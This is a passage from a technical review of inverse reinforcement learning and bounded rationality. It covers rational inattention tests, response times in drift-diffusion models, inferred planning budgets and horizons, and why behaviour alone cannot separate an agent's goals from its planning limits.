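R₁(B₁) + R₂(B₂) ≥ R₁(B₂) + R₂(B₁)

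R₁(B₂) is the expected reward in the first environment if the agent pays attention as it did in the second. Information costs don't appear in the condition because swapping the two ways of paying attention leaves their total cost unchanged. So if a swap would increase the total reward, the agent can't have been choosing its attention well, whatever the information costs are. With more environments, no cycle of swaps may increase the total reward.

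This means the inspector's accuracy must not fall when the stakes rise. Suppose the inspector is right 88 per cent of the time when being right earns 2 points, and 73 per cent of the time when it earns 4. The total expected reward is 2 × 0.88 + 4 × 0.73 = 4.68. Swapping the two levels of attention would raise it to 4.98, so no cost of attention, whatever its formula, can explain these choices.

This answers the objection better than the click experiments do, because it works for every possible cost function. But it assumes that the observer knows the rewards and that the cost function is the same in both environments. If the inspector was tired when the stakes were high, attention may have taken more effort then. A modeller who allows the cost function to change in this way can explain away any fall in accuracy.

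### Why the test gives a range of answers

If an agent's choices meet both conditions, some cost of thinking could explain them, but usually many could. For example, the inspector is right 73 per cent of the time when 2 points are at stake and 88 per cent when 4 are. The more careful inspection wasn't worthwhile at the lower stakes, so it must cost at least 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 points more than the quick one. It was worthwhile at the higher stakes, so it must cost at most 4 × 0.15 = 0.60 points more. The true difference is about 0.43, but any figure in that range fits the choices equally well. Observing that the same inspector is right 82 per cent of the time when 3 points are at stake would narrow the range to between 0.36 and 0.51.

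Krishnamurthy gives each environment m an unknown information cost, z_m, and replaces the condition on cycles with one inequality for each ordered pair of environments:

R_m(B_m) − z_m ≥ R_m(B_l) − z_l

With 18 environments, this gives 306 inequalities, whereas the original condition covers about 262,000 subsets of environments. All rewards and costs that satisfy the inequalities explain the choices equally well, so the method returns all of them. Krishnamurthy's version also gives a finite cost to ways of paying attention that the agent has never used. Caplin and Dean's version made those costs infinite, so an observer couldn't use it to predict that the agent would pay attention in a new way.

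When the observer doesn't know the rewards either, the set becomes much larger. Doubling all the rewards and costs leaves behaviour unchanged, so an inspector who cares a lot and finds attention hard can look like one who cares little and finds it easy. If the agent values every outcome equally and attention has zero cost, both conditions hold whatever the agent does, much as the critics feared. Krishnamurthy excludes this solution by requiring the inequalities to hold by some positive margin, but an observer still can't tell the two inspectors apart.

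The same approach works for an agent that gathers evidence one piece at a time and decides after each whether to continue. Krishnamurthy shows that the expected total cost of continuing takes the place of K. The observer can run the test without knowing how long the agent took.

### A test on YouTube comments

Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, applied the test to about 140,000 videos from 2007 to 2015, with over 9 million users. They treated all users who commented on one category of video, such as gaming or news, as a single agent. The state was whether a video had more than 10,000 views after one day. Each of the agent's six possible actions combined a low or high number of comments (divided at 100) with a negative, neutral or positive balance of likes and dislikes, both measured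 after two days.

Hoiles and colleagues tested the 18 categories in pairs, treating each category as a separate environment. Ten categories, containing 90 per cent of the videos, met Caplin and Dean's conditions when paired with one another. They conclude that rational inattention describes about 56 per cent of categories. But those ten categories form only 45 of the 153 possible pairs, so 71 per cent of the pairs failed. When the cost had to take the standard mutual-information form, only two categories passed. A broader family of information measures raised this to three at most.

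Hoiles and colleagues also found that the pairs that failed missed the conditions by about 0.1 per cent of the typical size of the utilities, while the pairs that passed did so by about 0.7 per cent. They take this as a sign that commenting in every category is approximately rational. However, the rewards were unknown, so an agent indifferent to everything would meet the conditions exactly. Utilities that are almost equal will nearly satisfy the conditions for any behaviour, so near misses are weak evidence of rationality.

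The estimated utilities predicted commenting behaviour with 83 per cent accuracy, and they imply that users prefer to comment on popular videos. A simpler explanation is that popular videos have more viewers who might comment. Hoiles and colleagues fitted the number of comments as 0.023 × views^0.88, which gives about 76 comments for a video with 10,000 views and about 580 for one with 100,000. An observer could predict a "high" number of comments from the size of the audience, without knowing anything about users' attention or tastes.

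The pairs also compare different groups of people. The test assumes that one agent with one cost of attention faces two sets of rewards, but people who comment on gaming videos may have a different cost of attention from those who comment on the news. A pair could therefore fail the test even if both groups use their attention well. Testing the same people at several known stakes, as in the inspector example, would avoid both this problem and that of unknown rewards.

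## What does the time an agent takes to decide reveal?

Two inspectors may reject the same faulty part, one at a glance and the other after a long look. Tests of rational inattention use only the decision, so they treat the two inspectors alike. But an agent that prefers to think less has no reason to keep thinking once the answer is clear, so a long pause suggests that the options were close in value or that the problem was hard.

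Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, give the example of Anne and Bob, who both choose $40 in two weeks over $25 today. Anne decides in 5 seconds and Bob in 10, so Anne probably found the later payment more attractive, which would make her the more patient of the two.

### Choice and time in one model

Psychologists usually describe such decisions with the drift-diffusion model. The agent collects noisy evidence about options A and B and keeps a running total, which starts at 0. Evidence for A raises the total and evidence for B lowers it. The agent picks A when the total reaches a and B when it reaches −a, so a measures how cautious the agent is. On average the total moves by v per unit of time, where v is how much better A is than B. Random noise, with a variance of 1 per unit of time, pushes it up and down along the way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024),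 in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the formulas, which for a positive v are

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. With a set to 1, the results are:

| Difference in value (v) | Chooses the better option | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
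| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

The first formula is the Boltzmann formula with β equal to 2a, so the model keeps the noisy-rational account of choices and adds a prediction of decision time. That prediction is most useful when preferences are strong. An agent with v = 2 and one with v = 4 both pick the better option nearly every time, but the second decides in about half the time.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, connect the model to the loss an agent incurs for every moment it keeps collecting evidence. People don't always stop at the right point. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, review experiments in which people with a fixed total time spent too much of it on choices between nearly equal options. The participants earned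 more when the researchers cut slow decisions short. A long pause can therefore be good evidence that two options were close, even if the agent would have done better to choose at random.

### What people infer from a pause

Gates and colleagues tested whether people interpret one another's pauses in this way. Their model observer uses Bayes' rule to work backwards through the drift-diffusion model from both the choice and the decision time.

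In the first experiment, 415 participants watched videos of someone choosing between two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. They then rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item, on what amounts to a scale from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strong preference). Ratings fell by about 2.9 points for each extra second. About one participant in ten ignored the time and always gave the maximum rating.

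The second experiment asked 478 people to predict a choice they hadn't seen. Suppose someone picks A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9. Neither choice compares B with C, but the slower decision suggests that C came close to A, so C is probably better than B. Participants rated the chance that the person would pick C over B at 58 on average, where 50 meant that either choice was equally likely. If the person had instead picked B over A quickly and C over A slowly, participants favoured B, at 65. When the choices alone settled the order, the figures were 72 and 75. The model predicted the right direction every time, but it also predicted equal confidence in the first two cases. People apparently infer more from decision times when the items they are comparing were chosen than when they were rejected.

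Three further experiments, with 480 or 481 participants each, described the chooser as cautious or careless. In the model, a cautious chooser has a high value of *a* and seldom decides quickly without a strong preference. In all three experiments, participants inferred stronger preferences from fast choices and from cautious choosers. The model also predicts that speed matters more when the chooser is cautious. Only one experiment found a statistically significant effect of this kind, and its participants were the worst at recognising which choosers were careless. People evidently take caution into account, but these results are weak evidence that they combine it with time as the model does.

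When an agent pauses over a puzzle, by contrast, it is working out what to do. *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation* (Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2023) studies such pauses in Rush Hour, a game in which players slide cars around a grid to let a red car out. Its model estimates how much thinking a puzzle needs by running a solver that tries to avoid unnecessary thought. The solver starts from the goal, lists what is in the way, and tends to tackle whatever looks easiest to clear. Each move it considers takes about 1.8 seconds. A puzzle that requires considering 5 moves should therefore take 9 seconds, which leaves 21 seconds of a 30-second pause unexplained. A puzzle that requires considering 15 moves should take 27 seconds, so a 30-second pause is about what one would expect.

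Participants watched videos in which an unseen player called Alex paused, announced a solution and then carried it out. There were 12 puzzles with three pause lengths each. In one experiment, 120 people judged how much of the pause Alex had spent daydreaming. In another, 120 people judged how much of the solution Alex had remembered from an earlier attempt. Berke and colleagues compared the average judgements with three models:

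| What the model assumes observers use | Correlation, daydreaming | Correlation, remembering |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking needed by an efficient solver | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Thinking needed by a solver that searches every option in turn | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Number of moves in the solution | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The efficient solver matched people's judgements better than the rival solver did, and the difference was statistically reliable in both experiments. People thus seem to assume something like resource-rational planning when they judge how long a problem should take. But the rival solver was very inefficient, and a moderately inefficient one might have matched their judgements just as well.

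These judgements require some idea of how fast Alex normally thinks, which participants got from two practice videos. Without it, people might use their own speed, and quick solvers would then judge too often that Alex was daydreaming. *No signatures of first-person biases in Theory of Mind judgments about thinking* (Berke, Sterling and colleagues, 2024) tested 300 people for this mistake. All but six said that they had tried to solve at least some of the puzzles themselves. Yet among the roughly 200 whose speed the researchers could compare directly, the correlation between solving time and judgements of daydreaming was only 0.02. The 95 per cent interval, from −0.12 to 0.16, rules out a strong bias but not a slight one.

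The same approach works for other inferences. *Thinking about thinking through inverse reasoning* (Berke and Jara-Ettinger, 2021) uses it to predict how people explain an agent's pauses in a maze. *People Reconstruct Others’ Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems* extends it to judgements of how fast someone reasons.

### Algorithms that use the clock

Konovalov and Krajbich showed that timing a single choice can reveal something about a person's preferences. They offered 61 people an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50, and 44 declined. Those who declined faster tended to dislike losses more, as estimated from all 30 of their choices (rank correlation 0.43).

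They also estimated preferences without looking at the choices. People are slowest when they are nearly indifferent, so the method takes the slowest tenth of a person's decisions, calculates for each the preference that would make its two options equally good, and averages the results. Across four sets of data on risk, patience and fairness, these estimates correlated with the usual choice-based ones at 0.44 to 0.71. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about half of the variation between people, but an observer who couldn't see the choices would otherwise have no estimate. Scimex's *We can guess the choices of others* describes an experiment in which human observers learned how somebody liked to share money from decision times alone, though they did better when they also saw the decisions.

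Decision time also shows which choices to trust. When Konovalov and Krajbich gave people the same gambles twice, the choices they later reversed had taken 2.36 seconds the first time, compared with 1.4 seconds for those they repeated.

Li and colleagues combine choices and times in a simple way. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the two formulas above imply that

mean choice / mean time = v / a

A system that asks somebody to compare many pairs of products can calculate this ratio for each pair and fit it by ordinary linear regression. This helps an online shop whose customers skip nearly everything, because they still skip the products they most dislike faster than the ones that tempt them.

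To test the method, Li and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three existing experiments, then simulated a system that had a limited time to find that person's favourite option. The system made fewer mistakes when it used decision times as well as choices. Because the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, these results show how much decision times could help if real people did too.

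More recent work applies the idea to training language models, where developers pool the judgements of many anonymous raters. Suppose one rater in four strongly prefers answer X (v = 2) and the other three slightly prefer Y (v = −0.5). With a = 1, X wins only 45 per cent of the comparisons, although the average preference (0.125) favours it. The minority takes 0.48 on average to decide and the majority 0.92, so the times show that the minority cares more, which the choices alone don't.

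Echenique and colleagues give faster choices more weight. They prove that the weighted average converges on the true average preference even if each rater makes only one choice. Their method assumes that all raters share the same a and estimates it from how rare the very fastest responses are. This works because v has hardly any effect in a very short time, so only an unusual run of noise can carry the total to a boundary that quickly.

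They tried this on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and $10 later. The target was the average of preferences estimated separately for each person. That average has two numbers, one for money and one for delay, which together define a direction, and they measured the angle between that direction and each method's estimate. The angle was roughly 6.5 degrees without response times and 3.6 degrees with them (cosine similarities of about 0.993 to 0.994 and 0.998). The improvement was modest because estimates that ignored response times were already accurate here.

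*ResponseRank* (2025) treats response times as a sign of how strongly raters prefer one answer. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a system that learns a new person's preferences from a few examples can't always succeed with choices alone, and that adding response times removes this limitation. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for tuning language models don't yet record response times.

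### What else makes people slow or fast?

All these methods need to distinguish preference from the other things that affect decision time, the first of which is caution. Suppose one walker has caution a = 1 and strength of preference v = 1, while another has a = 2 and v = 0.5. Both choose the better shop 88 per cent of the time, but the first takes 0.76 units of time on average and the second takes 3.05. The ratio v/a is 1 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so an observer who assumed that they were equally cautious would think the first walker's preference was four times as strong, when it is only twice as strong.

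Repeated choices solve this problem. The share of choices gives a × v, which is 1 for both walkers, and the ratio gives v/a. Multiplying the two gives v², and dividing the first by the second gives a². For the second walker, these are 0.25 and 4, which correctly give v = 0.5 and a = 2. An observer who sees each person only once, as with anonymous raters, can't do this. A hasty rater then looks like one with strong feelings and gets extra influence over the average. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between raters, and leave a full treatment to later work.

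People spend some of the measured time reading the question and pressing a button rather than deciding. Adding a delay of 0.3 for these steps to the earlier figures for a = 1 lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.23 when v = 2, and from 0.2 to 0.15 when v = 0.2. The stronger preference still looks stronger, which may be why Li and colleagues found that ignoring the delay hardly affected their system's ability to find the favourite. The delay would matter more to an observer who wanted the exact strength of a preference or relied on the fastest responses to estimate a.

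Distraction is harder to deal with. If someone daydreams and then decides normally, the pause is longer but the choice doesn't change, and an observer who has seen many of their decisions can spot the unusual one. But if poor attention slows the build-up of evidence throughout, v falls. The person becomes slower and less consistent, exactly like someone who cares less, and repeating the same question won't reveal the difference. Asking a question where the preference is already known might. Almost everyone prefers $25 today to $25 in a week, so a person who hesitates over that choice is probably slow for some reason other than indifference. Li and colleagues suggest tracking people's eyes to filter out inattentive responses.

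Habit has the opposite effect because it makes people decide quickly. Gates and colleagues suggest representing such a bias by starting the running total nearer to one boundary. Suppose a walker likes both shops equally, a = 1, and the total starts at 0.8 instead of 0. The walker chooses the habitual shop 90 per cent of the time, and the average decision time is only 0.36. An observer who didn't know about the habit would calculate v/a as 0.8 / 0.36, or about 2.2, and wrongly infer a strong preference.

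Repeated choices can also help reveal a habit here. In the basic model, an agent that faces the same question many times is equally fast whichever option it picks. But the walker with the habit takes 0.25 on average to choose the usual shop and 1.32 to choose the other. A gap like this suggests a habit but doesn't prove it. Konovalov and Krajbich point out that the gap also appears if the difference in value seems larger on some occasions than on others.

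Estimating all these quantities for each person takes a lot of data. When Konovalov and Krajbich fitted caution, delay and sensitivity separately to each person's decision times in the experiment on patience, they had to exclude 16 of the 39 people because their estimates reached the limit of the allowed range. People also decide faster with practice, whatever they prefer, which further complicates the estimates.

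Decision times would also only partly help with the two shops. If the drift depends on the value left after subtracting the effort of the search, a walker who values A at 10 and subtracts 6.5 hesitates as long as one who values A at 3.5. Their decision times should differ only if the first walker starts working out the way to A before deciding. That walker's pauses would then grow with the number of turns, while someone who prefers B would set off at once however complicated the way to A became.

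## Can goals and planning limits be learned together?

An observer with only a record of actions, such as a GPS trace or the moves of a chess game, may know neither what the agent wanted nor how well it could plan. Most methods for measuring attention, memory and planning effort avoid this problem by assuming that the observer knows the reward function. A few instead estimate both the reward and the limit from the same behaviour. They keep the problem manageable by fixing the kind of limit in advance, such as a cap on how many steps the agent can search, so only the limit's size has to be estimated along with the reward.

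### Budgets the observer can't see

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) starts with an example much like the two shops. An agent prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue one when the path to the orange star becomes harder to find but not longer. A Boltzmann model can't account for this switch either.

Jacob and colleagues add an inference budget, the amount of computation the agent spends before it acts. For each decision, agent i draws a budget b from its own distribution p_i, plans until the budget runs out, and acts on the result. The observer never sees b, and so adds up the probability of the action over every value it might have had:

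P(action | state) = Σ_b p_i(b) × π(action | state; R, b)

Here π describes the choices of a planner with reward function R that stops planning after b steps. The observer looks for the reward function and the budget distributions that together make the recorded actions most probable.

This gives a new explanation of the walker's choices between the two shops. Suppose the walker finds the way to A only when the budget is large enough, and otherwise goes to B. A walker who has found both shops picks A 90 per cent of the time, as before. To pick A 2 times in 10 overall, the walker must have enough budget on about 22 per cent of walks, since 0.22 × 0.9 is about 0.2. The shops' values stay at 10 and 6 in both layouts.

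The thinking cost of 6.5 explained the same choices, but the two explanations predict different choices if A becomes more valuable. If A is worth 20, a walker who weighs that value against a cost of 6.5 will pick A 98 per cent of the time, while a walker with a randomly drawn budget will still find A on only 22 per cent of walks. This budget, like the random search budget in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, doesn't depend on the stakes, so the walker is limited but not resource-rational.

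Jacob and colleagues add up over budgets without planning separately for each one. They use anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment and still give an answer, and which build each step on the one before. For example, a search that looks 20 steps ahead first looks 1 step ahead, then 2, and so on. If the observer saves the answer at each stage, one 20-step run gives the likelihood for every budget up to 20. Separate runs would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps. As in ordinary IRL, the observer still has to plan again for each reward function.

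### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In each, they compared it with a rival that explained differences between agents in some other way:

| Task and what the model had to predict | Inferred budget | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated maze: next move | 44% | 20% |
| Colour game, players grouped by skill: colour the speaker meant | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colour game, rounds grouped by difficulty: colour the speaker meant | 82.7% | 83.5% |
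| Chess, players grouped by rating: next move | 44.17% | 43.77% |

The maze result is the weakest evidence, though it looks the most impressive. Five simulated agents, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps, headed for exits with different rewards, and the researchers generated their moves from the budget model. The rival Boltzmann model did worse than guessing at random among four directions, which would be right 25 per cent of the time. The value it assigned to a move depended only on the best exit the agent could still reach afterwards, with no penalty for distance. If agents can retrace their steps, that exit is the same whichever way they move, so the model has almost no basis for predicting their direction.

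Jacob and colleagues set the rewards in the maze themselves, so they could also check whether the method recovers goals. But under the heading of predicting rewards, they report that it recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly. They suggest that the remaining errors in predicting moves came entirely from errors in the inferred rewards. If so, the method inferred the agents' limits better than their goals. Some errors were unavoidable, though, because the simulated agents chose partly at random.

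The colour game comes closer to a test on real goals. A speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out, and the researchers know which colour the speaker meant. The budget is how many rounds the speaker reasons about the listener. A speaker with no budget uses any word that literally fits. One who reasons one round further chooses a word that would lead a literal-minded listener to the right colour, and may call a purple patch "blue" because another patch is more obviously purple.

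In 46,994 rounds of this game, budgets hardly helped the observer work out what speakers meant. They improved accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, or about five rounds in a test set of roughly 4,700, and a model that took every speaker literally was right 83.3 per cent of the time. One reason is that even the literal model saw all three colours, so it could learn much of the effect of context without reasoning about the speaker. The inferred budgets were still plausible, since the weakest players came out as purely literal speakers and the stronger ones as a mixture.

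In chess everyone wants to win, so the goal was known. Jacob and colleagues used about six million moves to learn how promising each position was, then held those values fixed while they estimated each player's budget, the number of positions searched. In the rival model, which also used search, players differed in how much they trusted their first impression of a move over the search results. The budget model's advantage was about 48 of 12,040 test moves.

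Inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. The link with time is encouraging, because a clock limits how long people can think. The link with rating is harder to interpret, because a strong player may recognise a good move at once, while a model whose players differ only in how much they search would infer a long search.

### A planning depth for each moment

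People plan further ahead in some situations than in others, so a single budget distribution for each person may be too simple. Kim and colleagues let planning depth depend on the situation. They start from adversarial IRL, which trains two networks against each other. One learns a reward function by learning to distinguish a person's actions from a simulated agent's. The other, which controls the agent, learns to earn that reward, making the agent's actions harder to tell from the person's.

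The standard version assumes that the agent takes all future rewards into account. Kim and colleagues replace it with several agents that share one reward function. Each adds up the reward over a different number of steps, h, and relies on a learned estimate for everything later, much like the "plan-until-habit" agent described earlier. When training is over, they freeze these agents and fit a router, a small network that decides how much weight each depth gets in each state:

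π(action | state) = Σ_h p(h | state) × π_h(action | state)

They applied the method, called SC-AIRL, to two existing sets of data. In one, 52 people guided a figure across simulated roads within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake every other car. The depths ranged from 2 to 10 steps for crossing and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for driving. Kim and colleagues kept some road layouts and traffic scenarios out of training, then measured how often each model's most probable action was the one the person took:

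| Model | Pedestrian crossing | Highway overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mix of depths, fixed for each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Mix of depths, chosen in each state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Plain imitation, no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

In the crossing task, a single limited depth produced most of the gain over the standard method. The router improved predictions further in both tasks, but some of its advantage may not come from a better account of planning. Kim and colleagues fitted it directly to people's actions, so it partly imitates them, which the standard method does not do. Averaging several separately trained agents may also improve predictions, even when their depths mean little. In one highway training run, giving the four depths equal weight everywhere scored 0.688, while the router scored 0.720.

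Plain imitation, which learns what people do in each state without inferring why, did better than every method that learned a reward. But on the highway, a model that always predicted "do nothing" would match plain imitation and beat SC-AIRL, because people did nothing in 79.4 per cent of the held-out moments.

Measuring accuracy at single moments can also miss errors that build up over a whole crossing, so Kim and colleagues let the models cross the road by themselves and compared their success rates with people's. SC-AIRL's rate differed from the person's by 0.178 on average, compared with 0.280 for the standard method and 0.190 for plain imitation. But each person had only eight held-out crossings, and they calculate that even a model with exactly the right success rate would be off by about 0.12, so the difference between SC-AIRL and plain imitation means little.

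The better planner apparently didn't change the inferred goals much. The rewards learned by SC-AIRL and by the standard method had an average correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving. Rewards from two training runs of SC-AIRL correlated at about 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the model of planning altered the reward only slightly more than retraining with different random numbers did. The standard method may have been roughly right already, or both methods may have made the same mistakes. Training also gave both methods part of the answer by adding a penalty for collisions and, for crossing, a bonus for reaching the other side. Kim and colleagues say they don't treat the learned reward as the true one.

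The correlations with anxiety and impulsivity scores mentioned earlier were weak or mixed. More anxious people varied their planning depth less when crossing (rank correlation −0.30), but the link weakened to −0.23 and lost statistical significance once the analysis allowed for how well people had scored. Impulsivity correlated with the change in depth near vehicles negatively for crossing (−0.18, not significant) and positively for driving (0.29). Kim and colleagues point out that people in general planned less deeply near cars when crossing and more deeply when driving, so impulsive people may exaggerate the usual change. This is possible, but the highway measure was unstable, as estimates of the same people from different training runs correlated at only about 0.20.

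### Discount rates and fixed horizons

A low discount factor, γ, is another way to represent a short-sighted planner. At γ = 0.9, a reward five steps away counts for 59 per cent of its value. At γ = 0.5, it counts for 3 per cent. Most IRL methods need someone to choose γ beforehand. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead estimate it for several experts who share one reward function. Their example is an intensive care unit, where some doctors take patients off a ventilator sooner than others.

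Differences between experts provide the extra information. Yao and colleagues assume noisy-rational experts and guess a discount factor for each. The observed behaviour gives one equation for each combination of expert, state and action. The unknowns are the shared reward in each state and the value each expert places on being there. With four actions, every additional expert adds four equations per state but only one unknown, so wrong guesses about the discount factors become harder to reconcile with the behaviour.

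Yao and colleagues tried different pairs of discount factors in a small artificial task with two experts, and for every pair they found a reward function that reproduced the experts' behaviour exactly. About 40 per cent of those reward functions led to poor decisions in new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors, out of about a million combinations, had a reward function that reproduced the behaviour. The same was true in two other artificial tasks.

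That is a large improvement from adding one expert, but it depends on knowing exactly how each expert behaves in every state. With real data, the observer would have to accept approximate solutions, so more combinations would fit. A second method, for experts who make no random errors, ranked the experts correctly by discount factor but did not find the true values. The rewards it learned still transferred well to new versions of the tasks, so an observer may not need to know the exact size of a planning limit to learn a useful reward.

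A discount factor is also ambiguous in a way that adding more experts does not resolve. A low γ could equally describe someone who finds it hard to look far ahead, which is a planning limit, or someone who sees the future clearly but cares little about it, which is part of their goals. A cap on planning depth is at least meant to represent only the limit.

The largest application of a limited horizon is in route planning. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) model a driver who weighs all possible paths for a set number of road segments, then assumes the best route from there to the destination. A horizon of 10 segments predicted routes most accurately, and the model trained 70 per cent faster than one that considered all paths the whole way. They hypothesise that people may plan this way too.

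The limited horizon contributed very little to the improvement of 16 to 24 per cent mentioned earlier, which was measured against hand-tuned routes. The gain over the next-best IRL method was 0.4 per cent for cars and 0.2 per cent for two-wheelers. The horizon was also a single setting for all drivers, chosen for speed and accuracy, so it is not an estimate of how far ahead any one of them was thinking.

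### Robots that work out what a task was for

A goal can be more complicated than a number for each destination. Somebody who shows a robot how to tidy a table may want the utensils upright in a pot, in order of size. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents such goals as short computer programs and infers them from one to three demonstrations. A model trained on images and text proposes candidate programs. A planner then scores each one by how sensible the demonstration would be if that program were the goal, and the model uses the scores to propose better candidates.

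As with the dot and the gap in the wall, a detour is evidence about the goal only if a more direct route was open. Zandonati and colleagues allow for imperfect demonstrators by using the Boltzmann formula twice, once for the choice of strategy and once for the movements that carry it out. They also assume that people favour a strategy with many easy ways to succeed over one that works only if everything goes exactly right.

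The researchers tested the method on simulated tasks that involved sorting and moving objects. After three demonstrations of tasks about position and order, the inferred program produced the right result in new scenes 59 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when the first model relied on its own reasoning instead of the planner's scores. In tasks that also involved counting or conditions, such as moving the circles only if there is a triangle, the figures were 24 per cent with the scores and 14 per cent without them.

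This is good evidence for inferring goals through a planner, but the comparison was with using no planner, so it doesn't show that a limited planner works better than a perfect one. The method learns a demonstrator's goal but doesn't estimate how limited that particular demonstrator's planning is.

Unusually, Zandonati and colleagues scored the recovered goal separately from the robot's behaviour. On a real robot arm, the full method found a program equivalent to the intended one in three of four long tasks. The versions without the planner's scores never found one, though their programs sometimes produced the right result in a new scene by coincidence. The robot also failed with the right program when it couldn't plan how to carry it out on a cluttered table.

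### Predicting behaviour and recovering goals

A reward function can improve predictions by being wrong about what people want. Barnes and colleagues describe a road in Nottingham that the map wrongly marked as private because it had a gate, which was never closed. The system learned to predict that drivers would use the road by giving the gated stretch a large positive reward, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. This improved the predicted routes, even though the gate was not why drivers took the road.

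The walker and the two shops show when such a mistake matters. Suppose three observers have watched the walker in the layout where A is hard to find. One only records how often the walker chose each shop. Another infers that A is worth just 3.5 to the walker. The third infers that A is worth 10 and that the walker finds it on 22 per cent of walks. Then somebody puts up a sign that makes the way to A obvious:

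| What the observer learned | Predicted share choosing A, original streets | Predicted share choosing A, with the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Past choices only | 20% | 20% |
| A is worth 3.5, B is worth 6 | 20% | 20% |
| A is worth 10, B is worth 6, budget often too small | 20% | 90% |

No amount of data from the original streets can show which of these observers is right, because they all predict the same behaviour there. If the aim is only to predict behaviour on those streets, as in a traffic forecast, this does no harm, and the simplest observer may be the best choice. But an observer who wants to help the walker needs to know whether to put up the sign.

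Jacob and colleagues and Kim and colleagues held back some of their data, which tests whether a model can predict behaviour in new situations of the same kind. Testing whether the model has inferred the right goal requires either a goal the researchers already know, as in the colour game and the robot tasks, or a change that affects the planning limit but not the goal. Kim and colleagues suggest checking the inferred planning depths by putting people under time pressure, and the same experiment could test the inferred rewards. Researchers could estimate the rewards from crossings people make in a hurry, then predict how the same people cross when they have twice as long to think. If the model has correctly separated the reward from the limit, the same reward should apply in both conditions, and only the planning depth should need a new estimate.

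## Can behaviour alone separate goals from limits?

Putting up a sign or giving people more time can separate a taste from a planning limit, but only if it doesn't change the taste. An observer who sees the walker switch to shop A after a sign goes up has to assume that the walker didn't just come to like A better that day, which behaviour can't prove. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much depends on such assumptions, since if an observer assumes nothing about how an agent plans, any goal fits everything the agent does.

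### Four explanations of one walker

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by its reward function R and its planner p, which is whatever process turns rewards into actions. The policy π lists what the agent does in every situation. A planner and a reward function together explain the policy if p(R) = π.

Suppose the walker always goes to A when both shops are in view, and always goes to B when finding A takes a search. At least four explanations fit:

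| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for going to A when both are in view, 1 for going to B when A takes a search, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for going to A when both are in view, −1 for going to B when A takes a search, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent: follows a fixed rule and ignores rewards | 0 for everything |
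| Resource-rational: subtracts 6.5 for the effort of finding A | 10 for A and 6 for B |

Anyone can construct the rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations for any policy without knowing anything else about the agent. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. If a sign goes up and the walker chooses A, the observer can add a reward of 1 for going to A when there is a sign. The sign separated the three observers in the previous section only because each had a fixed prediction that the walker's choice could contradict.

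An assistant that acts on the wrong explanation can do a lot of harm. Suppose it must send the walker to shop A or shop B, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. If it picks A when A is worth −1 and B is worth 1, the walker loses 2, the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin is safest because it limits the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general proof by Everitt and colleagues that whatever an assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

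### Why not choose the simplest explanation?

The resource-rational explanation looks better because it predicts the effect of the sign, while the others seem to need a new entry for every situation. An observer might therefore prefer the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

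However, the indifferent planner can copy the resource-rational one. Its fixed rule can be "work out what someone who values A at 10 and B at 6, and finds searching hard, would do, and then do it". With a reward of 0 for everything, this takes barely more code than the resource-rational explanation and predicts the same response to the sign. In general, any explanation of a policy contains a program for that policy. A few extra lines turn that program into a rational, anti-rational or indifferent explanation, so these three explanations are always among the simplest.

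Reversing a goal is just as easy. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so a person's true goals and their exact opposite have explanations of similar length. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the copied programs can run about as fast as the originals. Nor does limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward function alone. A reward of 0 is as simple as a reward function can be, and "take the highest" is about as simple as a planner can be.

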